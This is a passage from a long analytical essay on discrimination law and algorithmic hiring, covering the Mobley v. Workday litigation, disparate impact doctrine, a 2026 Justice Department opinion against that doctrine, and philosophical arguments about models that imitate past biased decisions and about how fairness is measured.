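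The European test can also go further than Title VII. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), an electricity company had mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, saying that this prevented tampering, while customers elsewhere had theirs at about head height. The EU's Court of Justice told the Bulgarian court that even if no other measure would work as well, it had to consider whether the harm to residents was out of proportion to the company's aims. Title VII doesn't require this last step, so an employer whose model meets a real need may use it if nobody can find an equally good substitute, however large the gap between groups.

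### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent application of the US test to hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court in San Francisco. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time, once less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

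Mobley's first complaint failed at the first step of the test. The court held that one person's experience could not show a broad disparity caused by a specific practice (Law and the Workplace, *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Mobley amended the complaint, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let most of it proceed. Workday had argued that the law did not cover a software vendor. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), she held that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if employers delegate to it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates, as Mobley plausibly alleged. She reasoned that this must hold even when software does the work, because otherwise employers could hand discriminatory decisions to outside software and leave applicants with little recourse.

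According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in the same ruling, because Mobley had no specific facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. The disparate impact claims on race, age and disability survived. If the law forbade only intentional discrimination, the case would probably have ended with that ruling.

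In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) found that Mobley had adequately alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (Law and the Workplace, 2025) reports that the court rejected Workday's argument that the tools might affect applicants differently from one employer to another. But the decision was preliminary. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, adds that the collective excludes people screened only on criteria that an employer chose for itself. For them, Workday's software just applies the employer's criteria, as a spreadsheet would. The court left open whether any disparity comes from employers'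 preferences or from Workday's algorithms.

On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed additional claims against Workday under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens people out on "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday calls the allegations false and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

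On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue as a class. The radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports their allegation that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which may lead it to reproduce existing racial and other biases. Workday disputes the allegation. If it is right, the tools are learning at least partly from whom employers chose in the past.

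Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes. It opposed the class action and asked the court to break up the age collective of more than 15,000 people, arguing that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of them. It also said that the plaintiffs, in their declarations, describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a reasonable warning against treating a rejection as evidence of what the software did. But it is weak evidence about disparate impact, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will report rejections from both sets of employers. It would be better to compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants in each set. Lin will hear both motions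 on 9 March 2027.

### Whether the test suits learned systems

Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argued in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that disparate impact doctrine is "a poor fit" for decisions made by learned systems. The doctrine developed around tests like Duke Power's, which an employer chooses because it has some theory about what the job requires. A machine learning program can select features without any such theory, by keeping those that correlate with the label. Kim argued that if an employer can prove job-relatedness by pointing to that correlation, the defence is nearly circular, because the program was built to find correlations. The problem may lie in biased labels or unrepresentative data, which a challenger will struggle to find from outside. She proposed requiring employers to show that such flaws do not explain the disparity,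 and relying more directly on Title VII's ban on classifying workers in ways that limit their opportunities.

By contrast, Yunsieg Kim and Jacob Eisler (2026) argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that the test suits algorithms better than it suits the people it was written for, because algorithms have three useful properties.

A model applies the same criteria every time, so a challenger does not have to find a pattern in inconsistent decisions. Large language models vary somewhat from one answer to the next, but Kim and Eisler argue that the models' behaviour over many applicants is stable enough to measure. They cite research by An and colleagues, who had several such models score about 361,000 résumés and found consistent racial and gender disparities.

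A model's decisions can also be replicated. An investigator can run the model again, alter one input and see what changes, which nobody can do with a manager's past judgment. A model also makes it easier to identify the particular practice being challenged. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together, because thousands of managers had made their own decisions about pay and promotion without any common way of exercising that discretion. Applicants who were all assessed by the same model have a common practice to challenge. It is also easier to propose a less discriminatory alternative to a model than to a manager's judgment, because a developer can remove a feature, retrain the model and measure the difference.

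Kim and Eisler call the remaining property flatness, meaning that a model, however complex, is one fixed process with no competing motives. A manager's decision, by contrast, mixes explicit criteria with mood, office culture and unconscious bias, and a challenger cannot separate them. Kim and Eisler answer the complaint that modern models are black boxes by replying that people are too, and that a court can measure a disparity from inputs and outputs without looking inside.

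Kim and Eisler are largely right about how to detect a disparity. At St George's, Collier needed only two runs of the program to expose its bias. But flatness describes a model better than a hiring process. Workday said in its November filing that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides which to switch on and how to configure them. Recruiters then decide what to do with the scores. Kim and Eisler cite the May 2025 ruling that there was a unified policy, but that was an early finding based largely on allegations, and Workday is now asking the court to undo its result.

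Their claim about business necessity is weaker. They argue that a company whose engineers cannot explain a model will find it hard to show that the model is job-related. That follows only if courts demand an explanation. An employer can show that scores predict sales without knowing why, just as psychologists can check a test against later performance without a full theory of what it measures. If courts accept such evidence, opacity does little to hurt the employer's defense, and Pauline Kim's objection stands. The objection is strongest against models that imitate past decisions, because a model trained on hiring decisions will match them whether or not they had anything to do with the job. The two articles conflict less than they appear to, since Kim and Eisler are most persuasive on how to prove an unequal effect and Pauline Kim on what should count as a justification.

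The Supreme Court's worry about second-guessing private and governmental priorities probably still applies to models, although Kim and Eisler also suggest that it loses its force because a model leaves no human discretion to inhibit. People still choose the labels, the features and the cut-off, and if the labels are past decisions, the model reflects the priorities of whoever made them. A housing authority that favours veterans has the same interest in defending that choice whether its staff or its software applies it.

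### What challengers can find out

Successful lawsuits are uncommon, which is surprising if algorithms are so easy to test. Kim and Eisler attribute this to challengers' lack of information. Applicants often do not know that an algorithm has assessed them, and those who suspect it see only their own result, while proving disparate impact requires results for whole groups. Kim and Eisler think the law itself is sound and that obstacles such as trade secrets and uncertainty about vendors' liability are secondary.

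Mobley supports the first half of this explanation better than the second. The plaintiffs know which tools they are challenging and have lawyers and an expert, but they still cannot get much of the data, in large part because of legal rules. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a ruling of 29 May 2026 that let Workday withhold the results of its own bias tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege applied. The magistrate judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it. She did order Workday to produce the workforce reports it files with the government, since it uses the same tools on its own applicants. In July, as Strydom recounts, the court added that Workday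 does not possess the customer data either, although the data is on its servers. Meanwhile, some employers have told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The data the plaintiffs did obtain contains no ages, so by Workday's account their expert could not analyse age, which is the basis of the collective.

The most novel of the three remedies Kim and Eisler propose is to let testers sue after submitting invented applications to a system, as courts have allowed in housing since 1982. A similar test has already worked in hiring. In 2023 the EEOC obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected older applicants. According to the agency's complaint, a rejected applicant reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered an interview.

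Testing of this kind is good at finding what a model responds to, but it cannot measure disparate impact by itself. In the sales example, pairs of invented applications would show that a career break cuts the chance of an interview from 40% to 15%. The impact ratio also depends on women being four times as likely as men to have had a break, and finding that out requires records of the real applicants.

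The other two proposals would supply such records. Employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms would have to report outcomes by protected group, and regulators would have a right to audit aggregate results without seeing source code. Existing workforce reports would not be enough, because they count employees by job category, race and sex, and omit age and rejected applicants. The right to audit would also help only if regulators chose to use it. Kim and Eisler note that the Trump administration indicated in a June 2026 legal memorandum that it would stop pursuing disparate impact claims because it considers them constitutionally suspect. Private plaintiffs can still bring such claims under the 1991 Act, but they have the least access to the data.

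## The case for forbidding only intentional discrimination

On a different view, only intentional discrimination should be forbidden. An employer owes every applicant equal treatment, meaning the same rules whatever the applicant's race or sex, but it does not owe any group an equal share of the jobs. Groups differ in things such as age, schooling and where they live, so almost any requirement will select them at different rates. A firm that marks men and women down by the same amount for a career break has treated them equally, even if more of the women have had one.

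US constitutional law already takes this approach to the government's own conduct. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a neutral law is not unconstitutional simply because it burdens one race more than another. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), it upheld a state law that put veterans first for civil service jobs, although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. To win, the challenger had to show that the legislature chose the policy at least partly "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it.

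Supporters also argue that liability for unequal results causes discrimination. An employer that fears a lawsuit can defend its selection methods in court, which is slow and expensive, or quietly hire by race to make a lawsuit less likely. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, gives the fullest official version of this argument in its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office reasons that employers are always under this pressure because nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some protected group.

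### Ricci v. DeStefano

The standard example of that pressure is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave written and oral exams to 118 firefighters seeking promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58.1% of white candidates passed, compared with 31.6% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates. Under the city's rules, only the ten highest scorers were eligible for the eight lieutenant vacancies, and all ten were white. Of the nine candidates eligible for the seven captain vacancies, seven were white and two were Hispanic.

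City officials worried that Black and Hispanic firefighters would sue over the disparate impact, and after heated public hearings the city threw out the results and promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter, all of whom had passed, then sued for disparate treatment.

The Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy wrote that the city had rejected the results because of the candidates' race. He held that Title VII forbids this unless the employer has "a strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The gap in pass rates was enough to start a disparate-impact case but not to win it. The city's consultants had based the exams on a detailed study of the two jobs, and nobody had shown that a different exam would have been equally valid with a smaller gap. One suggestion was to give the oral exam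 more weight than the written one, but Kennedy found no evidence that this would have been as valid. He added that changing the weights after seeing the results might itself have broken the law. But he accepted that an employer may consider race before giving a test, when designing it to give everyone a fair opportunity.

Justice Ginsburg, writing for the dissenters, would have let an employer drop a test if it had good cause to believe it could not defend the test as a business necessity.

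Kennedy interpreted only the statute and expressly left the constitutional question open. Justice Scalia joined him but wrote separately, and alone, that the Court had merely postponed the "evil day" when it would have to answer that question. He argued that disparate impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales" because it makes employers examine the racial results of their policies and base decisions on them. If the government may not discriminate by race, he reasoned, it may not require employers to do so either. Scalia considered saving the law by treating unequal results only as evidence that helps to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, but he doubted this would work because the statute has no good-faith defence for employers.

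### The 2026 opinion

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give enforcement low priority. According to the Justice Department, the order says such liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups. In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are constitutional as the agency interprets them. The office answered on 9 June that they are not.

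The office starts from the rule that the government may not discriminate by race, or compel or encourage private parties to do so. It argues that if employers face liability for unequal results alone, many will protect themselves by making decisions based on race, and the government will have indirectly caused discrimination that it may not practice itself. When one reading of a statute raises a serious constitutional problem and another plausible reading avoids it, lawyers are supposed to choose the second. The office therefore adopts the idea that Scalia had doubted, concluding that disparate impact should lead to liability only where it reveals a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

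The office's model is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a Supreme Court decision on section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. Congress had amended that section to forbid certain discriminatory results, and courts had read it broadly for decades. In *Callais* the Court held that the section imposes liability only when the circumstances support "a strong inference" of intentional discrimination. Challengers don't have to prove what officials were thinking, but they must rule out innocent explanations. For example, they must produce an alternative electoral map that meets all the state's legitimate aims just as well. The office wants *Griggs* updated in the same way, with three limits.

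The first concerns the business necessity defence. The office requires only that a practice be rational, convenient or helpful for some valid business purpose, and presumes that common requirements such as aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. In the sales example, the firm would no longer need records showing that long career breaks reduce sales, and could probably just point out that someone who has been away may not know the current products.

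The office would also require strict proof of causation. From the first complaint onwards, a challenger would have to show that a particular practice caused the gap, rather than an outside factor or another of the employer's practices. Applicants seldom have the data to do this when they file.

Finally, the challenger must identify an alternative that has a smaller disparate impact and is equally effective, taking cost into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgment prevails. The office reasons that an employer that refuses a change with no downside probably wanted the unequal effect, while one that refuses a costlier change probably just wanted to avoid the cost. A challenger might still win by proposing to count only breaks of more than two years, which would predict sales better on the facts given earlier. But this is uncertain,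 because the office also writes that only practices with no plausible link to the job can create liability.

The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's interpretation is unconstitutional and that a much narrower form of disparate impact liability survives. Some descriptions of the opinion overstate this conclusion. In the headline of *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a supportive post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, such liability "Is Unconstitutional". The opinion leaves age discrimination aside, so its reasoning does not cover the age claims against Workday.

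### Objections from Griggs and the statute

Duke Power lost although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, which is an obvious difficulty for this position. The office replies that this finding was controversial, given the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests, and that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. This is a fair point about the facts, but it does not describe the Court's reasoning. Burger wrote that the absence of discriminatory intent does not save practices that work as "built-in headwinds". The office's list of requirements it presumes to be job-related also includes high school graduation, so it covers both requirements that the Court struck down in *Griggs*.

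The other main objection is that Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991. The office answers that Congress did not define business necessity, and that courts have sometimes read "necessary" to mean merely useful. But the Act refers back to the decisions before *Wards Cove*, and the office's standard appears weaker than even the one in *Wards Cove*. Congress also distinguished disparate impact from intentional discrimination. The 1991 provision on damages allows them for "unlawful intentional discrimination" and excludes practices that are unlawful because of their disparate impact. That exclusion would make little sense if such practices were unlawful only as evidence of intent.

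Former EEOC leaders published a response to the opinion. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, they argue that the Supreme Court has for years treated the two kinds of liability as compatible, and they criticise the office for relying on a concurrence that no other justice joined while ignoring how the *Ricci* majority reconciled the two. The office can reply that the majority reconciled them only by interpreting the statute and did not rule on the constitutional question. In *Inclusive Communities*, the 2015 housing case, the Court also warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions.

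The constitutional argument is therefore stronger than the statutory one. A Supreme Court that agrees with *Callais* might well narrow Title VII, but it would be changing what Congress enacted more than interpreting it. The claim about pressure on employers also needs better evidence. The office supports it mainly with judicial opinions and legal scholarship, not with data on how often employers hire by race to avoid lawsuits. *Ricci* shows that this can happen, and that the law already penalises an employer that gives in to the pressure without good evidence.

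### What the government has withdrawn

Federal agencies have been dismantling the rules based on the older reading. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations for organisations that receive federal money. Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026) reports that the Labor Department sent the White House a rule in March 2026 to cut back its antidiscrimination regulations.

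The EEOC has gone further since the June opinion. It rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, effective 6 July. In October it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories, according to *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026). On 8 December it voted 2–1 to stop requiring large employers to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. The dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, said that erasing the data would make discrimination "harder to prove" (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, 2026). Lucas argues that the agency can still subpoena such data during an investigation.

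The federal government is withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines, which four agencies adopted in 1978 to explain how employers should check their selection procedures, but it has not finished. The Office of Legal Counsel considers their demands on employers unlawful. OPM, the government's personnel office, has removed references to them from its federal hiring rules, effective 31 July. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that the EEOC is withdrawing its own version in two parts. It planned to rescind the guidance on checking tests in November 2026, effective the following January, but the record-keeping requirements must go through public comment before they can be withdrawn. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a rescission to the White House for review. There was no sign of a final rule by early December.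 In June, according to DirectEmployers (2026), the White House regulatory office renewed its approval of the record-keeping requirements until June 2029.

None of this changes Title VII, which only Congress can amend. The June opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind judges, and *Griggs* remains binding precedent. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate impact claims, and some states have stricter laws. Withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines may even leave employers worse off. As National Law Review points out, employers lose an accepted method of proving business necessity but can still be held liable. Courts may continue to follow the guidelines' principles.

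### Whose intent counts

A model has no motives, so a rule about intent has to apply to people. They could be the recruiters whose decisions became the labels, or the managers and developers who later chose to have a model copy those decisions.

The cases are easy when the model uses the protected trait. If it takes sex as an input and scores women lower, the employer is treating women differently because of their sex, whatever its aim. Accurate scores do not excuse this. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The generalisation was true, but the Supreme Court held that the employer had discriminated against individual women, many of whom would not live longer than the average man. St George's would also have discriminated intentionally, even if Franglen wanted only to match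 the selectors and had no separate aim of keeping women out.

Suppose the sales firm leaves sex out of its table. Unknown to the managers, some of its past recruiters disliked hiring women and used career breaks as an excuse to reject them. The recruiters discriminated, but nobody who built or uses the model did. On the intent-only view, the firm may keep using the model, and the women it rejects have no claim, even though they are losing interviews because of the recruiters' prejudice. A supporter would say that the women the recruiters discriminated against deserve a remedy for those original decisions, and that the firm now applies one rule to everybody.

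The position is harder to defend if the firm knows that its past decisions were discriminatory. Suppose an internal inquiry finds that recruiters rejected women for being women, and the firm trains on their decisions anyway, again with sex removed. Under *Feeney*, knowing that a policy will hurt women is not the same as choosing it for that reason. The firm may just want a cheap model and have no other records. A man with the same career break would also get the same score, so no woman could show that she would have done better as a man.

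On the other side, if the recruiters decided by sex, a firm that knowingly sets out to match their decisions is trying to reproduce sex-based differences in treatment. *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986) offers some support for this view. A North Carolina agricultural service had openly paid its Black staff less, and it went on paying some of them less after it merged its Black and white branches. The Supreme Court held that each unequal pay cheque was a new violation, even though the pattern began before Title VII applied. The analogy is imperfect because the service underpaid the same identifiable group, whereas the model penalises anyone with a career break.

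The Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning suggests a test. If the firm could have trained on sales figures, or removed the tainted recruiters' decisions, at little cost and with no loss of accuracy, its refusal to do so would be evidence that it wanted the old pattern. If clean labels were unavailable or very expensive, that evidence would be much weaker. Under this test, knowingly imitating overt discrimination would often, but not always, count as disparate treatment. US law has no settled rule to this effect, and a court might insist on direct evidence of motive.

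A rule that depends on what the firm knew gives it a reason not to check its old decisions for discrimination. An employer that never checks is legally safer than one that checks, finds discrimination and hesitates over what to do about it. Supporters of the rule could answer by treating deliberate ignorance as evidence of intent, but in most firms the ignorance would not be deliberate, because nobody would have thought to check.

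### When correcting a model would be unlawful

The intent-only view also restricts attempts to make a model fairer, because it protects every applicant equally, including white people and men. The table compares this view with the law as courts have so far applied it to employers.

| Change to a hiring model | Intent-only view | Existing precedent and statute |
|---|---|---|
| Measure selection rates by race or sex | Lawful, if the figures do not then drive decisions about people | Lawful |
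| Remove a penalty for belonging to a group | Lawful, and required by equal treatment | Lawful, and required |
| Drop a feature because it does not predict good work | Lawful, whatever the effect on each group | Lawful |
| Drop the same feature to raise one group's selection rate | Unlawful | Probably lawful when designing the model; after the results are in, needs a strong basis in evidence |
| Add points or lower the cut-off for one group | Unlawful | Unlawful for employment tests since 1991 |
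| Prefer an under-represented group under a temporary plan | Unlawful, except perhaps to remedy specific past discrimination | Sometimes lawful |

The ban on adjusting scores comes from the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also forbids different cut-offs based on any trait that Title VII covers. A model's score probably counts as the result of an employment test. The last row rests on *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), which allowed some voluntary affirmative action. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that the EEOC's withdrawal of its guidelines does not reverse these decisions. Relying on them is now riskier, however, because an employer can no longer defend itself by showing that it followed the guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines*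 (2026).

The fourth row matters most for learned systems. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that even a racially neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Lucas similarly told NPR that a decision is unlawful if workforce data motivated it "in whole or in part." This reasoning extends to sex, so the same edit to the sales model could be lawful or unlawful depending on the reason for it. A firm may switch to counting only breaks of more than two years because its sales records support the change, but not to raise the women's impact ratio from 0.8 to 0.96, even though every applicant would get the same score either way. Most developers who examine a model for bias will have both reasons.

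This is hard to reconcile with the office's third limit. An employer may be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparate impact, but it may also be liable for adopting the alternative because of that smaller impact. The employer can probably change its model for that reason only once it has strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case, as *Ricci* requires, although the office doubts that even this would satisfy the Constitution.

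On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case on a related problem, *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), about admission to four selective middle school programmes in Maryland. The parents who brought the case allege intentional discrimination under the Constitution, so it does not concern disparate impact liability under Title VII. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, their lawyers, Roper, Kieser and colleagues (2026), say the school board wanted a different racial mix and changed its neutral criteria to get one. The board began comparing pupils with others at similar schools, which made entry harder for those at high-performing schools, where many Asian American pupils were concentrated. At one programme the Asian American share of those invited fell from 45.6% to 31.5%.

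The district later switched to a lottery for pupils who score well enough on a standard test, again compared with pupils at similar schools. By the parents' figures, pupils at the schools with the least poverty needed a mathematics score at the district's 93rd percentile to enter the science lottery, while those at the schools with the most needed a score at the 60th. The lower courts dismissed the challenge to the lottery because Asian American pupils were not under-represented among those admitted, compared with those who applied (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*).

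The Court will decide whether challengers must show that kind of harm to the group as a whole, a question on which federal appeals courts disagree. The parents argue that the Constitution protects individuals, so a pupil who loses a place because of a racially motivated rule has a claim even if other pupils of the same race do well. According to the docket, their brief is due on 10 December and the school board's on 19 January 2027. If the parents win, a public university that reweighted its admissions model to change the racial mix could face a claim from a group that still won more than its share of the places. The challengers would still have to prove why the university made the change, and they would naturally look to the developers' records of which models they compared and on what measures.

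## The case for a standard independent of past decisions

Imitation, the disparate impact test and the intent-only rule all let an organisation keep some patterns only because its staff followed them in the past. Under the most demanding position, past practice is never in itself a reason to keep a pattern. An organisation that wants to know whether its model decides well needs a standard it could also have used to judge the recruiters.

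### From what people do to what they should do

In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) start from the philosophical principle that a statement about how things are cannot by itself establish how they ought to be. They call the mistake of thinking otherwise the naturalistic fallacy, a term G. E. Moore coined in 1903. Their example is the argument that because few people tell the truth, it is ethical not to tell the truth. The argument fails because its conclusion makes an ethical claim and its premise does not. In the sales example, "our recruiters marked applicants down for career breaks" is a fact about recruiters. To conclude that a model should do the same, the firm needs another premise, such as that the recruiters were right.

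A developer might instead offer the general premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues grant that this would complete the argument, but they reject it. Most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would cheat too. People also see values in others that they would not want to have themselves. The premise probably sounds plausible because, as *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out, "values" can mean either what people find desirable or ethical principles. Few people would object to a machine with sound ethical principles, but a record of behaviour shows at most what people found desirable.

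Kim and colleagues define mimetic alignment as training a machine to imitate what people do, prefer or say they value. Anchored alignment instead ties the machine's behaviour to things that matter in themselves, such as honesty, fairness and health. An anchored machine would be honest even where most people are not, whereas a mimetic one would only match the average person's honesty. As an example of imitation going wrong, they cite Amazon, which spent four years trying to build software that picked out promising résumés. The company gave up because its data came mostly from men and the predictions favoured men.

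Imitation can also go well. Johnson and Kuipers built a robotic wheelchair that learned to move through a crowd by watching pedestrians, and it learned to keep to the right. Kim and colleagues remark that it might have learned to jostle on a packed New York street. The wheelchair behaved well because its designers applied a standard of their own when they picked considerate people for it to copy. Kim and colleagues call this mixture of imitation and an independent standard hybrid alignment.

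An anchored system still needs facts about what people do. Pushing into a line of traffic without waiting for a gap is wrong where other drivers don't expect it, but may be acceptable where they expect it and make room. The principle is the same in both places, and local custom is one of the facts needed to apply it. Hiring records could similarly show what a job involves and who seemed able to do it.

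### Injustice in accurate data

An employer could take job performance as its independent standard and hire whoever is likely to do the work best. Hellman (2020) argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that this still leaves a moral problem. Better measurement helps when injustice has made the data wrong, for example because biased managers rated women's work lower than it deserved. But data can also accurately record what injustice has done to people, and a more accurate model then makes those effects count against them more reliably.

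Hellman's clearest example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Abused women are more likely to die in a given year, so a life insurer that sets accurate prices will charge Amy more. The insurer had no part in the abuse, but it uses the abuse as its reason for the higher price and so adds a financial harm to the physical one. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. A decision-maker compounds an earlier injustice when it treats that injustice, or its direct effects, as a reason to act in a way that leaves the victim worse off.

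The words "or its direct effects" extend the argument to hiring. In Hellman's example, Aliyah lacks skills that employers want because the state distributed money unjustly and she went to a poor school. An employer that rejects her for lacking those skills isn't thinking about her school. Hellman holds that the employer still compounds the injustice, because it decides which criteria to use and cannot ignore why some applicants fall short. Changing the criteria may not help much. In another example, Darnell earns little because employers have discriminated against him. A lender considers credit history, health and marital status instead of income, but discrimination may have damaged all three.

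Hellman thinks that compounding an injustice is a reason against a decision, but that other reasons can outweigh it, so she doesn't conclude that the lender must give Darnell a loan. She thinks insurers should charge Amy the ordinary price and spread the cost over all their customers, by law if necessary, since an insurer that did so alone would lose business to its rivals. The principle may matter to employers only when they are choosing between applicants of nearly equal ability. They don't have to prove what happened to each applicant, but the more likely an injustice is, the more it should count.

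Hellman sees the business necessity defence as consistent with this, because it rules out practices that compound injustice without a good enough reason. But her principle is stricter. Even if diplomas had predicted good work at Duke Power, she would have counted the state's inferior schools for Black children as a reason not to require diplomas.

### Eidelson's criticism

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that accurate selection can be objectionable but doubts that Hellman has explained why. He thinks Amy's case is persuasive instead because the higher price falls on someone already badly off through no fault of her own, and because an insurer that treats abuse as one more pricing variable may seem to accept the abuse.

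To separate these reasons from Hellman's, Eidelson imagines a state that decides which prisoners to release early by using a personality test that measures how prone they are to violence. One prisoner does badly on it because he was abused as a child. The test would be just as useful if nobody had ever abused a child. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner only what it owes others who are as badly off, as dangerous and as responsible for their situation. By the same reasoning, an employer that rejects Aliyah does her no special wrong, because it would want the same skills in a just society.

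Eidelson's own objection concerns the future. When good jobs and wealth correlate with race or sex, employers come to treat those traits as signs of ability. People who expect rejection then have less reason to train, which sustains the gap. He calls this patterned inequality. Choosing the best applicants would prolong it even if the employer could predict performance perfectly. Real predictions make it worse because able people from a disadvantaged group tend to look less promising beforehand. His account also covers cases that Hellman's does not. A minimum height for prison guards keeps out many women, although women's shorter average height doesn't result from a past wrong.

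Hellman replied that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions. Eidelson's account is probably easier to apply to hiring models, since developers can measure present gaps between groups but can seldom find out why a particular applicant lacks a skill. But it offers Aliyah less, because she can object only as a member of a group whose position needs to improve, and only if hiring her would improve it. Eidelson accepts that trying to help a group can leave it worse off, as when a bank relaxes its criteria to reach more Black borrowers and many of them go bankrupt.

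Hellman is more convincing when a model uses the injustice itself, as Amy's insurer does, than when it uses an ordinary skill. That would limit her principle's reach considerably, and *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* argues that algorithmic decisions rarely breach some versions of it. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, suggest sorting the cases by whether a prediction's value as evidence itself depends on structural injustice. They contrast software that directs police using historical crime data with cameras that record offences as they happen. In hiring, a typing test would be informative in any society, whereas a postcode might predict weak skills only because the state had underfunded the local schools.

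### Measuring fairness against the record

In 2020 England cancelled its school-leaving exams because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades that matched each school's past results. Excellent pupils at schools with weak records received lower grades than they deserved, and this disproportionately affected Black, Asian and minority ethnic pupils. After a public outcry, pupils received the grades their teachers had predicted. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, observe that if the aim was to reproduce historical trends, the algorithm worked as designed.

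"Bias Preservation in Machine Learning" shows that many statistical measures of fairness share the weakness that a model that reproduced every label without error would always satisfy them. The paper calls these measures bias-preserving, and calls a measure bias-transforming if such a model could fail it. "Bias" here means any systematic tendency to decide in one group's favour, whether or not it is justified.

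Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for the sales job, and the label records whether a recruiter invited them to interview.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Invited by recruiters | 20 | 40 |
| Selected by the model, among those the recruiters invited | 15 | 30 |
| Selected by the model, among those the recruiters rejected | 5 | 10 |
| Equal opportunity: share of those invited whom the model selects | 75% | 75% |
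| Demographic parity: share of all applicants whom the model selects | 20% | 40% |

Equal opportunity, in this technical sense, requires the model to select the same share of each group's positively labeled applicants. The model meets this standard, selecting 75% in both groups. It fails demographic parity, which requires it to select the same share of all applicants in each group. If the model matched the recruiters' decisions exactly, it would select 100% of the positively labeled applicants in both groups, but it would still select twice as many men as women.

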